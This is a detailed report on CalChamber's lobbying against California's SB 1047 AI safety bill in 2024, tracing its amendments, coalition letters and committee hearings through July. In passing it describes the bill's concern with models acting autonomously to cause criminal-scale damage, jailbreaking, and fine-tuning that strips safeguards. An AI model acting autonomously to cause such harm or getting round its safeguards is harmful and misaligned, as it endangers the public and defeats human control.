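# The California Chamber of Commerce's opposition to SB 1047 in the 2024 legislative session

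## The bill, the Chamber and how opposition is registered in Sacramento

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in the State Senate on 7 February 2024. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), a statewide business lobby, led a coalition of trade associations against it from March until Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The text changed ten times before the veto, so an objection to the March version might not apply to the August one. To judge whether the amendments changed CalChamber's position, a reader needs to know the bill's original design and how a lobby in Sacramento, the state capital, registers and withdraws opposition.

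In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that proposes it or campaigns for it, and its author is the legislator who carries it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, which organised a one-sentence public statement in 2023 ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice is a youth-led campaign on AI policy. Economic Security California Action was concerned about market power. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for the first hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), quotes the group's argument that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models. That concern helps explain why a bill about catastrophic risks also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for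 research, and required developers and cloud operators to publish uniform prices.

### What the March text required

Wiener revised the bill on 20 March, before any committee had heard it. He kept most of the duties from the official February print, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), but tightened several definitions and added some relief for honest mistakes.

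The duties applied to the developer of a "covered model". CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a news site's page that reproduces successive versions of the bill, gives the March definition. A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, integer or floating-point. It was also covered if its developer used enough computing power that it could reasonably be expected to match a 2024 model above that threshold on common benchmark tests.

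Wiener told the committee that the largest models so far had probably used about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, so the bill was aimed at the next generation. The threshold of 10^26 matched the one for reporting in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The definition did not yet include cost. When Wiener spoke of models costing more than $100 million, he was describing which companies the computing threshold would cover. The benchmark test had a sensible purpose, since more efficient training might soon produce equally capable models with less computation. But Senate Judiciary Committee staff asked who would decide which benchmarks counted, and Wiener agreed to clarify the definition.

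A "hazardous capability" meant that someone could use a covered model to enable one of the following harms, in a way that would be significantly more difficult without such a model:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage;
- at least $500 million in damage by a model acting autonomously, in ways that would be criminal in a human;
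- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill's term for these outcomes was "critical harms". A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data) to bring the capability out.

Before training began, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later changes to the model, such as further training, new tools or the removal of safeguards. A shortcut let the developer make the finding by comparison with another model, unless the planned model would be the most capable yet. The planned model had to score lower on every relevant benchmark, and have no greater general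 capability, than a non-covered model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or a model that already had a determination.

A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons to the state under penalty of perjury, and was then exempt from most of the remaining duties. A developer that erred in good faith remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. Wiener added this good-faith provision in March. It did not cover unreasonable determinations, meaning those that ignored foreseeable risks or weaknesses in testing.

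A developer that could not make the determination could still train its model, a point central to an early dispute between CalChamber and the committee's staff. Before training, the developer had to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft, build the capacity for a full shutdown, and follow official guidance and industry best practice. It also had to write a safety and security protocol detailed enough for a third party to repeat its tests. It could not begin training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, it had to test the model and try again to make the determination. If it still could not, it could release the model only with reasonable safeguards, and not at all if an unreasonable risk remained, and a senior officer had to certify compliance every year. Every developer of a covered model had 72 hours to report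 a safety incident.

"Full shutdown" meant stopping a covered model, and all its copies and derivative models, on every computer within a person's custody, control or possession. Opponents called this a kill switch, and the Judiciary Committee's staff also used the phrase. A derivative model was a copy of another model, a modified version of it or a combination of it with other software, regardless of who made it. If a developer published its weights for anyone to download, whether full shutdown included other people's copies depended on whose custody the definition meant.

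The bill also reached the companies that rent out computing power. Its know-your-customer duty fell on anyone operating a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running flat out, would need about eleven and a half days to reach the training threshold. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to:

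- record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses;
- check that information every year and keep records for seven years;
- assess whether the customer intended to use the cluster to deploy a covered model;
- have the ability to carry out a full shutdown in an emergency.

The drafting is a little odd here: computing power sufficient for *training* triggered the duty, while the operator's assessment concerned *deployment*.

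A new office within the state's Department of Technology, the Frontier Model Division, would have received the certifications and protocols. It would also have issued standards, accredited outside certifiers, published anonymised incident reports and charged developers fees to cover its costs. The Attorney General would have enforced the law, with the Division advising on possible violations. Under the March text, the Attorney General "shall" sue on reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the law, although the committee's staff summarised this as an authorisation. A court could order the deletion of a model and its weights, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. It could also impose a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one.

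### CalChamber and the other chambers

CalChamber lobbies on bills across the whole Californian economy, from pesticides to pharmacy networks. Its lead advocate on SB 1047 was Ronak Daylami, a lawyer who specialised in privacy. Before joining CalChamber, she spent nearly ten years working in the Capitol, most recently as chief consultant (the senior staff expert) of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (CalChamber, 2022). She advised the committee's chair during the negotiation and passage of the California Consumer Privacy Act, according to her biography in an April 2024 CalChamber article on SB 1047. The committee was later the first in the Assembly to hear the bill. CalChamber made her a vice president in October 2025 (CalChamber, *Ronak Daylami*), and that December she joined Newsom's new California Innovation Council (CalChamber, 2025).

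Two other opponents have similar names. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the national business lobby, wrote to Newsom separately (*Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association based in Virginia, sent its own letter to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March, nine days before Wiener's revision. It dismissed the dangers behind the bill as imaginary. CalChamber, by contrast, agreed that the safe and responsible development of AI was important, but argued that the federal government was the right body to deal with it.

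### From the first committee to the governor

A Senate bill goes first to one or more policy committees, which consider its merits, and then to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which considers its cost. If the full Senate passes it, the bill goes through the same process in the Assembly. If the Assembly amends the bill, the Senate must vote again to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. The table shows SB 1047's progress through these steps, with dates and votes from CalMatters.

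| Stage | Date in 2024 | Vote (ayes–noes) | Amended texts before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 7 February | – | 20 March |
| Senate Judiciary | 2 April | 9–0 | 8 April, 16 April |
| Senate Governmental Organization | 23 April | 11–0 | 30 April |
| Senate Appropriations | 6 May and 16 May | 5–0 | 16 May |
| Senate floor | 21 May | 32–1 | 5 June |
| Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection | 18 June | 8–0 | 20 June |
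| Assembly Judiciary | 2 July | 9–1 | 3 July |
| Assembly Appropriations | 7 August and 15 August | 11–3 | 19 August, 22 August |
| Assembly floor | 28 August | 48–16 | none |
| Senate concurrence | 29 August | 30–9 | none |
| Governor | 9 September (received), 29 September (vetoed) | – | – |

Each appropriations committee has two dates because it places bills above a certain cost on its suspense file, then decides on all of them at a single later hearing. *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2024), the results sheet for 16 May, gives a count of 341 Senate measures. The committees stop many bills at this point, often without a public explanation. In 2024 these included AB 3204, which would have required businesses to register if they train AI on personal information, and which CalChamber also opposed. The suspense file therefore gives lobbies a chance to stop a bill without winning a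 floor vote.

### How a lobby opposes a bill

Most opposition starts with a letter to the bill's author or to the committee that will hear the bill. Where several groups agree, one drafts a coalition letter and the others sign. Committee staff read these letters and quote them in the analysis that members receive before the hearing. The Senate Judiciary Committee analysis quotes the coalition led by CalChamber at length and answers some of its points. It also names 41 organisations in support and nine opposed at that stage.

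Such lists need careful reading because a start-up and a statewide lobby each get one line. By October the number of opponents had passed a hundred, largely because small technology companies had been added. The last Senate analysis lists the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce as both a supporter and an opponent.

No CalChamber statement on SB 1047 from February 2024 is known, and the earliest known dated record of its opposition is a coalition letter of 26 March. The gap probably means little, because the Legislature could not act on the bill until 9 March and the first hearing was set for 2 April.

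At the hearing, each side usually has two lead witnesses, who get about two minutes each. Everyone else who speaks may give only a name, an organisation and a position. Two minutes leaves room for perhaps three objections, so the ones a group chooses to raise indicate its priorities in a way that a long letter does not.

Before a vote of the full Assembly or Senate, a lobby group can send every member a floor alert, a short notice urging a yes or no vote. Its last resort is a letter asking the governor to veto the bill, which it can send before the final vote. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's veto letter on SB 1047 was dated 22 August, six days before the Assembly passed the bill.

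All of these are based on a formal position, which CalChamber publishes as a label. CalChamber's (2024) status report on legislation as of 3 July uses the labels "Support", "Support If Amended", "Neutral", "Oppose Unless Amended" and "Oppose". Some of the bills that CalChamber most wants to stop also carry the tag "Job Killer". CalChamber uses "Oppose Unless Amended" to tell legislators that particular changes would end its opposition. "Neutral" often means that legislators have made such changes.

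AB 2552, an Assembly bill by Laura Friedman, shows how this works. It banned two rodenticides and, as first written, created a broad private right of action, which let private parties sue businesses under it. Amendments of 24 April removed the right to sue but kept the ban, and CalChamber moved from opposed to neutral. At least five other bills in the same report followed a similar path, including Wiener's own SB 988 on freelance contracts, so CalChamber was plainly willing to settle in 2024, even with Wiener.

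The Chamber also took different positions on different AI bills. It sponsored or co-sponsored one on teaching AI literacy in schools, supported another against AI-generated child pornography, and marked AB 2013, on the disclosure of training data, "Oppose Unless Amended". SB 1047 was marked simply "Oppose" and came first in its group in a report that ranks the bills in each subject by priority. The Chamber could still negotiate under that label, but the label did not specify a change that would end its opposition. Unlike AB 2552, SB 1047 had no obvious clause to trade away, because its enforcement section already left lawsuits to the Attorney General.

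## The Senate: the first letters and the spring amendments, March to May 2024

CalChamber's coalition argued against the bill in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee dated 26 March, six days after Wiener's revision and a week before the hearing. Daylami signed it on behalf of CalChamber and seven other associations, which represented national advertisers, Californian manufacturers, market researchers, software and internet companies, and businesses that want fewer lawsuits. One of them, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, put the letter online (CCIA (2024)). The eight groups opposed the bill outright and proposed no amendments that would have ended their opposition.

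### The objections of 26 March

The coalition objected at greatest length to the bill's vagueness. It asked what "a reasonable margin for safety" was, how near a model had to be to a hazardous capability to "come close" to it, and which "industry best practices" a developer had to follow. The bill did not specify any of these. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff conceded that the language was "arguably overly vague" and noted how many of the definitions and standards depended on reasonableness. Wiener replied that he had left the guidance open-ended on purpose, because nobody could yet list the right standards for a field changing so fast. He promised to keep working on it.

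The coalition also objected to using size as a proxy for risk. It argued that a small malicious model could be more dangerous than a large responsible one, and that the threshold would be obsolete within a year. It is hard to satisfy both this last complaint and the one about vagueness, because a fixed number is clear but soon becomes outdated. The bill's remedy was a benchmark test, which the coalition had also called uncertain. He told the committee that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it, although performance on any single task is harder to predict. Size therefore indicated when a developer should start testing, but it did not prove that a model was dangerous. The coalition was right that the bill would not have covered a small malicious model.

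The coalition was partly right about misuse by other people. It compared the bill's rule on fine-tuning by outside experts to jailbreaking (getting around a model's safeguards), and developers did have to allow for outsiders removing their protections. But the coalition also argued that a developer would be "automatically" liable for harm it could not have foreseen, and the March text was more lenient than that. It required reasonable safeguards and attention to foreseeable risks. A risk counted as foreseeable only if a comparable developer, the federal AI Safety Institute or another listed body had already identified it when the model came out.

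Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to copy and change, had more reason to worry. The bill's unclear definition of full shutdown might have required them to switch off copies on other people's computers, which they cannot do. The coalition argued that incident reporting would also force them to monitor every downstream use. This was an overstatement because, as the coalition itself noted, developers had to report only once they learned of an incident or of facts pointing to one. The coalition was right to object that the bill counted a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" as an incident without defining "unsafe".

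The bill did not specify who "operates" a computing cluster, and the coalition asked whether it was the owner of the hardware, of the software that runs the cluster, or of the particular instance (a customer's rented share of the machines). The coalition also objected that operators would have to collect personal data, guess what customers intended and install a kill switch. It did not mention that these duties applied only above a high threshold, which excluded nearly all cloud customers.

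The coalition argued that the Frontier Model Division had an "ambiguous and ambitious" remit and might write tests that conflicted with federal ones. Wiener later told senators that he was not asking a regulator to micromanage AI, and that the bill required neither a licence nor advance approval. He was correct, but developers without a safety determination still had to implement the Division's guidance before they could train a model.

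The bill limited penalties to 10 percent of what a developer spent on a model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. If a developer spent $100 million, none of it on labour, the limits were $10 million and $30 million. If $20 million of that went on labour, the limits were still $8 million and $24 million, so the coalition's estimate of "many millions" was fair.

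It also warned of criminal liability, because developers had to certify safety determinations under penalty of perjury. Perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, so an honest misjudgement would not have been a crime. But developers could not avoid the risk by declining to make a determination, because the 16 April version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), attached the same penalty to their annual certificate of compliance.

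Finally, the coalition argued that regulation should be left to the federal government. President Biden's executive order already required developers of high-risk models to notify federal officials and share test results, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was writing guidelines for testing. The coalition said a separate California law would add costs without making models much safer, and might drive developers to other states. Committee staff answered that the bill was broadly in line with the order. They added that seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had promised the White House in 2023 to test models externally and protect their model weights. But those promises were voluntary, and a company could reasonably make one while opposing a law that imposed fines.

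The coalition called the bill more far-reaching than anything in federal guidance or foreign law, partly because it "scopes in any fine-tuning" by customers. That was a poor reading, because customers did not take on the original developer's duties by fine-tuning its model. The main duties applied to covered models that were not derivative models, and a fine-tuned copy was a derivative model. The definition of a developer also excluded end users and companies that build applications on someone else's model. The original developer, however, had to guard against dangerous derivatives.

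Three parts of the bill drew no objection at all: the public computing cluster, the uniform price schedules and the protections for whistleblowers.

In a written reply to concerns about innovation, included in the committee's analysis, Wiener argued that the bill would affect only a "very small handful" of developers, whose models cost more than $100 million, and that most AI start-ups would have no new duties. He also wrote that he had modelled the duties on the practices of leading companies. His reply was a good answer to the charge that the bill was too broad, although the $100 million figure was not yet in the text. It did little to address the charge of vagueness, because the small number of affected developers would not make the bill any clearer to a company close to the threshold.

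### The Judiciary hearing of 2 April

The transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) shows that Daylami testified for CalChamber as the first of two lead witnesses against the bill. She said that CalChamber's main concerns "boil down to workability issues" and that two of the bill's core terms, safety determination and hazardous capability, were vague. She objected to holding developers liable even when a third party jailbreaks a model, and closed by urging national consistency and offering to work with Wiener.

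In her two minutes, she did not mention fines, perjury, the Frontier Model Division or the "catch-22" that the coalition had alleged in its letter over the timing of the safety determination. The article that CalChamber published the next day mentioned potential criminal liability near the top and gave the penalties and the new office a bullet point each. The Chamber thus presented a harsher bill to its own readers than to senators, who heard about a drafting problem that the author might fix.

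Wiener did not answer Daylami directly. He had addressed the federal argument before she spoke, by asking how many laws Congress had passed on social media and data privacy. He replied most sharply to the other opposing witness, from Chamber of Progress, who had argued that the bill favoured large incumbents. Wiener pointed out that the group's members included Google, Meta and Amazon.

Senator Dave Min, a Democrat, worried that California could not pay for regulators good enough to judge such complicated risks. He urged Wiener to consider a stripped-down version of the bill but voted for it anyway. Senator Roger Niello, a Republican, said that California's rules could not prevent the harms if other states and countries did nothing. He neither supported nor opposed the bill.

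The committee's chair, Thomas Umberg, had the most influence on the text. He told Wiener that the bill was "a bit vague" and that its computing threshold might soon be out of date, and he suggested letting the Frontier Model Division change the metrics. He asked what would count as "reasonable cause" for the Attorney General to sue, since the law had no settled definition of the term. He also questioned joint and several liability, under which a company 1 percent at fault could have to pay all the damages. Some of these points helped developers, but Umberg also observed that the bill lacked punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish), and Wiener agreed to work on adding them.

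Umberg said he had received only two letters of opposition but "a bazillion phone calls". He asked opponents to send him "language, not a concept". Neither the coalition's letter of 26 March nor its next one contained draft language.

### What changed in April

Wiener amended the bill on 8, 16 and 30 April. The first round was minor, correcting a drafting error in the definition of a covered model, aligning the definition of AI with other bills and adding co-authors. The later rounds carried out much of what he had agreed with Umberg. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2024) lists the 30 April changes as the author's own amendments rather than ones a committee had voted to make.

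| Change | Effect on developers | Treatment in the coalition's letter of 8 May |
|---|---|---|
| The "limited duty exemption" replaces the positive safety determination | Same test, but applying for the exemption becomes optional | "A distinction without a difference" |
| The Attorney General may sue over a violation, and no longer must | Lighter | Listed |
| A court may award punitive damages | Heavier | Listed as making matters worse |
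| Safety tests must cover a model's use in modifying or creating other models | Heavier | Listed |
| Employees get an anonymous internal channel for complaints, with monthly updates | Heavier | Listed |
| The Frontier Model Division must publish guidance on thresholds by 1 July 2026 | More certainty, but a stronger regulator | Listed as making matters worse |
| "Covered guidance" no longer includes standards-setting bodies or academic and non-profit experts | Lighter | Not listed |
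| A model's autonomous behaviour is an incident only if it materially raises the risk of someone using a hazardous capability | Lighter | Not listed |
| The clause on joint and several liability goes | Little, because existing law still provides for it | Not listed |

Wiener presented most of these changes to the Senate Governmental Organization Committee on 23 April. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), he said he had removed the joint and several liability clause only because existing law made it unnecessary. He also named Imbue, a start-up that the bill would cover and that fully supported it.

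Ben Golombek spoke for CalChamber that day because Daylami was in another committee. His testimony followed hers closely, sometimes word for word. He still objected to "positive safety determinations", a term Wiener had removed a week earlier. He added that California should let the federal AI Safety Institute finish its work first. He also said that many of the Chamber's nearly 15,000 members were small businesses, some of them in the start-up centres of the Bay Area and Los Angeles.

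The argument did not persuade the committee's vice chair, Scott Wilk, a Republican who had abstained in the Judiciary Committee. He had since been reading about AI, and now said he would "rather err on the side of safety than innovation" and promised to vote for the bill. The only other opponent to speak was TechNet's lobbyist, who endorsed CalChamber's comments and said he looked forward to working on amendments.

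### The letter of 8 May

The coalition wrote again on 8 May, this time to the Senate Appropriations Committee. It now had ten signatories, after the California Land Title Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group joined. Another signatory, the Software and Information Industry Association, published the letter (SIIA (2024)).

In the best-known passage of its letter, the coalition dismissed the switch from a positive safety determination to a limited duty exemption as "a distinction without a difference". The coalition was right about the substance of the test. The new definition repeated the old one almost word for word, so a developer still had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety. A developer without the exemption also had the same duties as one that had failed to make the determination.

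The only real difference between the March and April texts was that the later one let developers go straight to the safeguards without first working out whether they could make the determination. The Judiciary Committee's staff had already predicted that most developers would be unable to make it before training, so in practice the amendment mainly saved them some paperwork.

The coalition was less convincing on the other changes. It listed four that it considered substantive and wrote that none eased its concerns. Its complaint about punitive damages was sound. Wiener had called that amendment a clarification, but Umberg had pointed out at the hearing that such damages would not be available unless the bill provided for them. The coalition also reasonably noted that the monthly updates to employees had no end date, so a company might have to keep sending them after fixing the problem.

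The guidance on thresholds is harder to reconcile with the claim. In March the coalition had complained that nobody could tell which models the bill covered, and the Division now had to help answer that question. The help would have come late, since most of the bill was due to take effect in January 2025 and the guidance was not due until eighteen months later. The coalition did not mention the delay and objected instead that the Division was gaining still more power. The same objection would have applied to any official who clarified the thresholds. The Legislature could have avoided it only by writing every number into the law, and the coalition had already argued that such numbers would soon be obsolete.

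It also left out some changes in developers' favour. In March the coalition had asked which standards-setting organisations counted under the definition of covered guidance. Wiener deleted those organisations from the definition, and the coalition dropped the question without acknowledging the change. The coalition also dropped its paragraph alleging a catch-22.

Other parts of the coalition's letter were out of date. Its first sentence still described a bill that required a positive safety determination, although the next section explained that Wiener had replaced that requirement. In the computing threshold, the coalition repeated a stray "in 2024" that he had agreed to delete at the first hearing. It also quoted the definition of a safety incident without the limit he had added on 16 April. The California Legislature's print of 5 June shows that the version the Senate passed in May no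 longer contained the word "unsafe" in that definition.

These errors suggest that the coalition prepared its letter by editing the March one, without checking each complaint against the amended bill. Its main objections still applied, because Wiener had left most of the bill's core unchanged, including the benchmark test, the definition of hazardous capability, the perjury clause and the duties on computing clusters.

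Some of the coalition's new points were more useful. It asked how the Division would protect the confidential documents developers would have to send it, and proposed that companies keep these records themselves. It wanted standards from NIST and the International Organization for Standardization to take precedence over the Division's. It also warned that federal agencies were developing their own know-your-customer rules for cloud providers, which might not match California's.

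The coalition added a budget argument suited to a committee that considers cost. It wrote that in "an incredibly challenging budget year" the bill would cost the state tens of millions of dollars, and that a hostile climate for AI companies would reduce future tax revenue. The letter gave no calculation for either claim. The cost claim was plausible for CalCompute, which would have needed hardware and staff, but weaker for the Frontier Model Division, which the bill allowed to charge fees. Senators Min and Umberg had already raised the budget at the April hearing.

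### The votes

No senator voted against SB 1047 in any of the three committees. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) records a 7–0 vote on 6 May to place the bill on the suspense file. The budget argument was most likely to succeed at that stage, but senators released the bill with amendments on 16 May. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2024) held back another AI bill, Angelique Ashby's SB 970, on the same day.

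The full Senate passed SB 1047 on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, with seven senators not voting. Senators sometimes withhold their vote to avoid openly opposing a colleague's bill, so probably more than one senator had doubts. The bill would still have passed by 32 to 8 if all seven had voted against it. Two months of letters and testimony from the state's main business lobby had almost no visible effect on the vote.

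The vote is weaker evidence of what senators thought of the text. Umberg had called the bill a work in progress and the first hearing "a first step in a very long journey". Min voted for it while predicting that Wiener would have to pare it down. Voting yes in May advanced the bill and left its problems to the Assembly. Wiener also chaired the Senate's budget committee, which gave his colleagues another reason not to block his bill.

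The opposition had more effect on the drafting, mostly where Umberg shared its concerns. He and his staff agreed that the bill was vague, and Wiener narrowed two definitions. The coalition also wanted a different kind of law, one that held users liable and left standards to the federal government, but the Senate made no changes in that direction.

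## The Assembly committees: testimony, a disputed exemption and an economic study, June to mid-August 2024

In the Assembly, SB 1047 went first to the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, where Daylami had once been chief consultant. The committee's staff rewrote more of the bill than any Senate committee had, and quoted two of CalChamber's objections at length to explain the changes. They narrowed developers' duty on full shutdown. They also agreed with CalChamber's complaint about the timing of the safety test, which it called a "catch-22", and then removed developers' only exemption.

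### The catch-22

CalChamber argued that the bill required developers to judge a model safe before training it, when they could judge its safety only by training and testing it. The coalition made this argument against the positive safety determination in its March letter, left it out of its May letter, and revived it for the Assembly against the limited duty exemption. In its analysis for the 18 June hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted the new version, in which CalChamber wrote that the bill put developers in "a perpetual catch-22" and stopped them from training frontier models "altogether".

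The bill never required developers to make the determination before training a model. The March text let a developer train without it if the developer adopted safeguards first, and the 5 June text, which the committee was considering, also allowed this. The bill already permitted what CalChamber said developers needed, which was to train a model in a controlled environment before assessing it.

A more modest version of the complaint would have been fair. Few developers could have claimed the exemption in advance, and the others had to predict the risks of a model that did not yet exist, because the bill banned training while an unreasonable risk remained.

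The committee's staff accepted the stronger version without checking it against the safeguards route. They wrote that CalChamber had explained why the timing put developers "in an impossible position", and they removed the exemption. The bill treated models above the computing threshold as risky, so the staff also thought it made little sense to excuse some of those models from every duty.

The amended bill required every developer of a covered model to write a safety protocol, assess the model's risks after training and certify compliance. From 1 January 2028, developers would also need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing the model. Under the earlier text, the Frontier Model Division would only have had to set up an optional accreditation scheme for auditors.

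The staff eased the bill for developers by replacing the ban on risky training with a duty to take reasonable measures against the risks. But before training, a developer still had to adopt a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the finished model would not pose an unreasonable risk. CalChamber could still object that developers had to predict a model's behaviour, although failing to predict it no longer clearly barred them from training the model.

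### Full shutdown

In the same letter, CalChamber argued that developers could not safely publish open-source models if they had to build in a shutdown capability and answer for uses they did not control. Wiener had already tried to address the shutdown objection in the 5 June text, which excluded models that people obtained under a licence open to anyone without negotiation. CalChamber rightly called the exclusion "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". The clause did not use the term "open-source artificial intelligence model", even though the bill defined it a few lines later.

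The staff replaced the clause with a definition of full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". A developer therefore did not need to be able to stop a copy that someone else had downloaded. The staff added that a developer could build the shutdown capability into its hardware instead of into the model.

This addressed the objection about downloaded copies but not the one about liability. A developer still had to put reasonable safeguards in place to stop derivatives, including some fine-tuned by other people, from causing critical harm. Responsibility passed to the person who fine-tuned the model only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model covered.

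The staff doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range. They cited leaked and possibly unreliable specifications that put the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI said that its models began to behave differently after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff estimated at roughly 200,000 tokens. On those figures, someone could change a model's behaviour with about one 65-millionth of the text used to train it. This was better evidence for CalChamber's complaint about downstream misuse than anything its witnesses said that summer. The staff's remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division reset both computing thresholds by regulation from 2027, but CalChamber objected to giving the Division that power.

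Some other June amendments also related to CalChamber's earlier complaints. Developers no longer had to implement official guidance, only consider it. Operators of computing clusters had to assess whether a customer meant to train a covered model, which removed the odd reference to deployment. The Division moved from the Department of Technology to the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member board with seats for industry, academia and open-source developers.

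### The Privacy Committee hearing of 18 June

Daylami again spoke for CalChamber, now "in strong opposition". According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), she called the amendments the most substantial so far and said they had turned the bill into a more straightforward list of requirements, but added that CalChamber was still reviewing them and that they did "very little" about its fundamental concerns. She listed these concerns as arbitrary thresholds, liability for other people's misuse, severe penalties, and duties before and after training that developers could not meet, and did not mention the catch-22.

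She conceded that the amendments had clarified the scope of the full-shutdown duty, but now objected that a developer might have to shut down harmless products built on a model along with dangerous ones. The definition did cover every derivative under the developer's control, dangerous or not. But the bill required only the capability to shut down, and it left developers to describe in their own protocols when they would use it.

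The second opposing witness came from a San Diego company that forecasts weather for farmers and landowners. He admitted the bill would not cover his model, but he feared that rules for large models would reduce investment and leave small companies with less to build on. He later said his company might spend $100 million on training over its lifetime. That spending would not have made the company a covered developer, because the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model.

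Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, asked what harm there would be in waiting. Wiener cited data privacy and social media, where he said legislators had acted only after the damage was done. Irwin also doubted that the state could hire enough experts for the Frontier Model Division and suggested giving it fewer functions. Wiener said the state would have to pay competitive salaries and he expected further changes to the Division.

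When Irwin asked how long safety testing took, Wiener called on Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and takes no position on legislation. Painter estimated that tests on the models then available took less than ten weeks and cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and several million. For a model that cost $100 million to train, testing would cost a single-digit percentage of that amount. His estimate undercut the claim that the assessments were unworkable, at least for those models, but it did not cover the legal risk, which concerned CalChamber more.

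Daylami told Irwin that companies might choose to develop AI in neighbouring states. Wiener called this "a little bit of a red herring", because the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, wherever they trained their models. If he was right, avoiding the law would mean giving up the Californian market, which would cost a developer far more than moving an office.

Wiener was less careful about liability. He said that only the Attorney General could sue, and only if a developer failed to do the safety evaluation and a catastrophe followed. But the bill also let the Attorney General seek a court order over an imminent threat to public safety, and its clause on civil penalties did not clearly require any harm. Wiener also argued that the bill's liability was much narrower than what developers already faced under tort law, the general law on compensation for harm. Joe Patterson,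 the committee's Republican vice chair, asked whether the bill would stop tort lawsuits. Wiener said it would not, so developers would face the new liability in addition to the existing one.

Two legislators also gave CalChamber a chance to say what it would accept. Josh Hoover, a Republican, asked the opposition what a better balance would look like. Only the weather forecaster answered, saying the law should punish harmful uses of AI and not regulate the mathematics. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked why companies that would have to comply with the European Union's AI Act objected to a milder California bill. Daylami said CalChamber had not had time to compare the two, but she had heard that SB 1047 went further in some respects.

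Bauer-Kahan then asked which enforceable federal rule the bill would contradict. Daylami did not name one, and said CalChamber wanted to see what the federal government produced before deciding whether California needed to add to it. She did not mention the reporting duty in President Biden's executive order, which the coalition had cited in March. The bill did not contradict that duty, and Wiener said he had modelled parts of the bill on the order.

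Other business groups were more specific. California Life Sciences, a trade association, registered as "opposed unless amended" and was negotiating an exemption for its industry. BSA, which represents software companies, registered the same position.

The committee passed the bill 8–0, with three members absent, according to LegiScan. Patterson had complained that he needed more time with such a large rewrite, and Bauer-Kahan apologised for the short notice. CalChamber had good reason not to have finished its review, but it had already decided that the changes were not enough.

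### The Judiciary Committee hearing of 2 July

Laura Bennett spoke for CalChamber two weeks later. She too opposed amendments that CalChamber was still analysing, this time on whistleblowers and enforcement, and said that, on a first assessment, "our issues will persist" (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary*, 2024).

Bennett said the bill made developers "guarantee" that they could prevent certain harms. She compared this to requiring the designer of a powerful engine to certify that nobody could ever use it to build a dangerous car, then holding the designer automatically liable if somebody did.

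The bill contained no such guarantee. The June text stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". A developer's annual certificate had to describe the critical harms its model might reasonably cause and assess the risk that its own protocol would fail to prevent them, so the bill allowed for some remaining risk. Wiener called the claim "simply untrue" and said that the bill did not impose strict liability (liability without fault). He answered the analogy by saying that the law already expects manufacturers to design engines with safety in mind, even though it also punishes reckless drivers.

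Still, the difficulty behind the comparison was real. An engine maker knows roughly how people use engines, whereas a model developer had to plan for fine-tuning by strangers. The Privacy Committee's staff had already suggested that such fine-tuning might be impossible to make safe.

The other opposing witness was Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who had co-founded the data company Databricks. He predicted that within a year of the bill's passage everyone would be using open-source models from overseas, probably from China. As evidence, he said that three of the six best open-source models already came from China, according to Chatbot Arena, a ranking his laboratory had helped create. Those models had become competitive without the bill, so their ranking was not evidence of what the bill would change.

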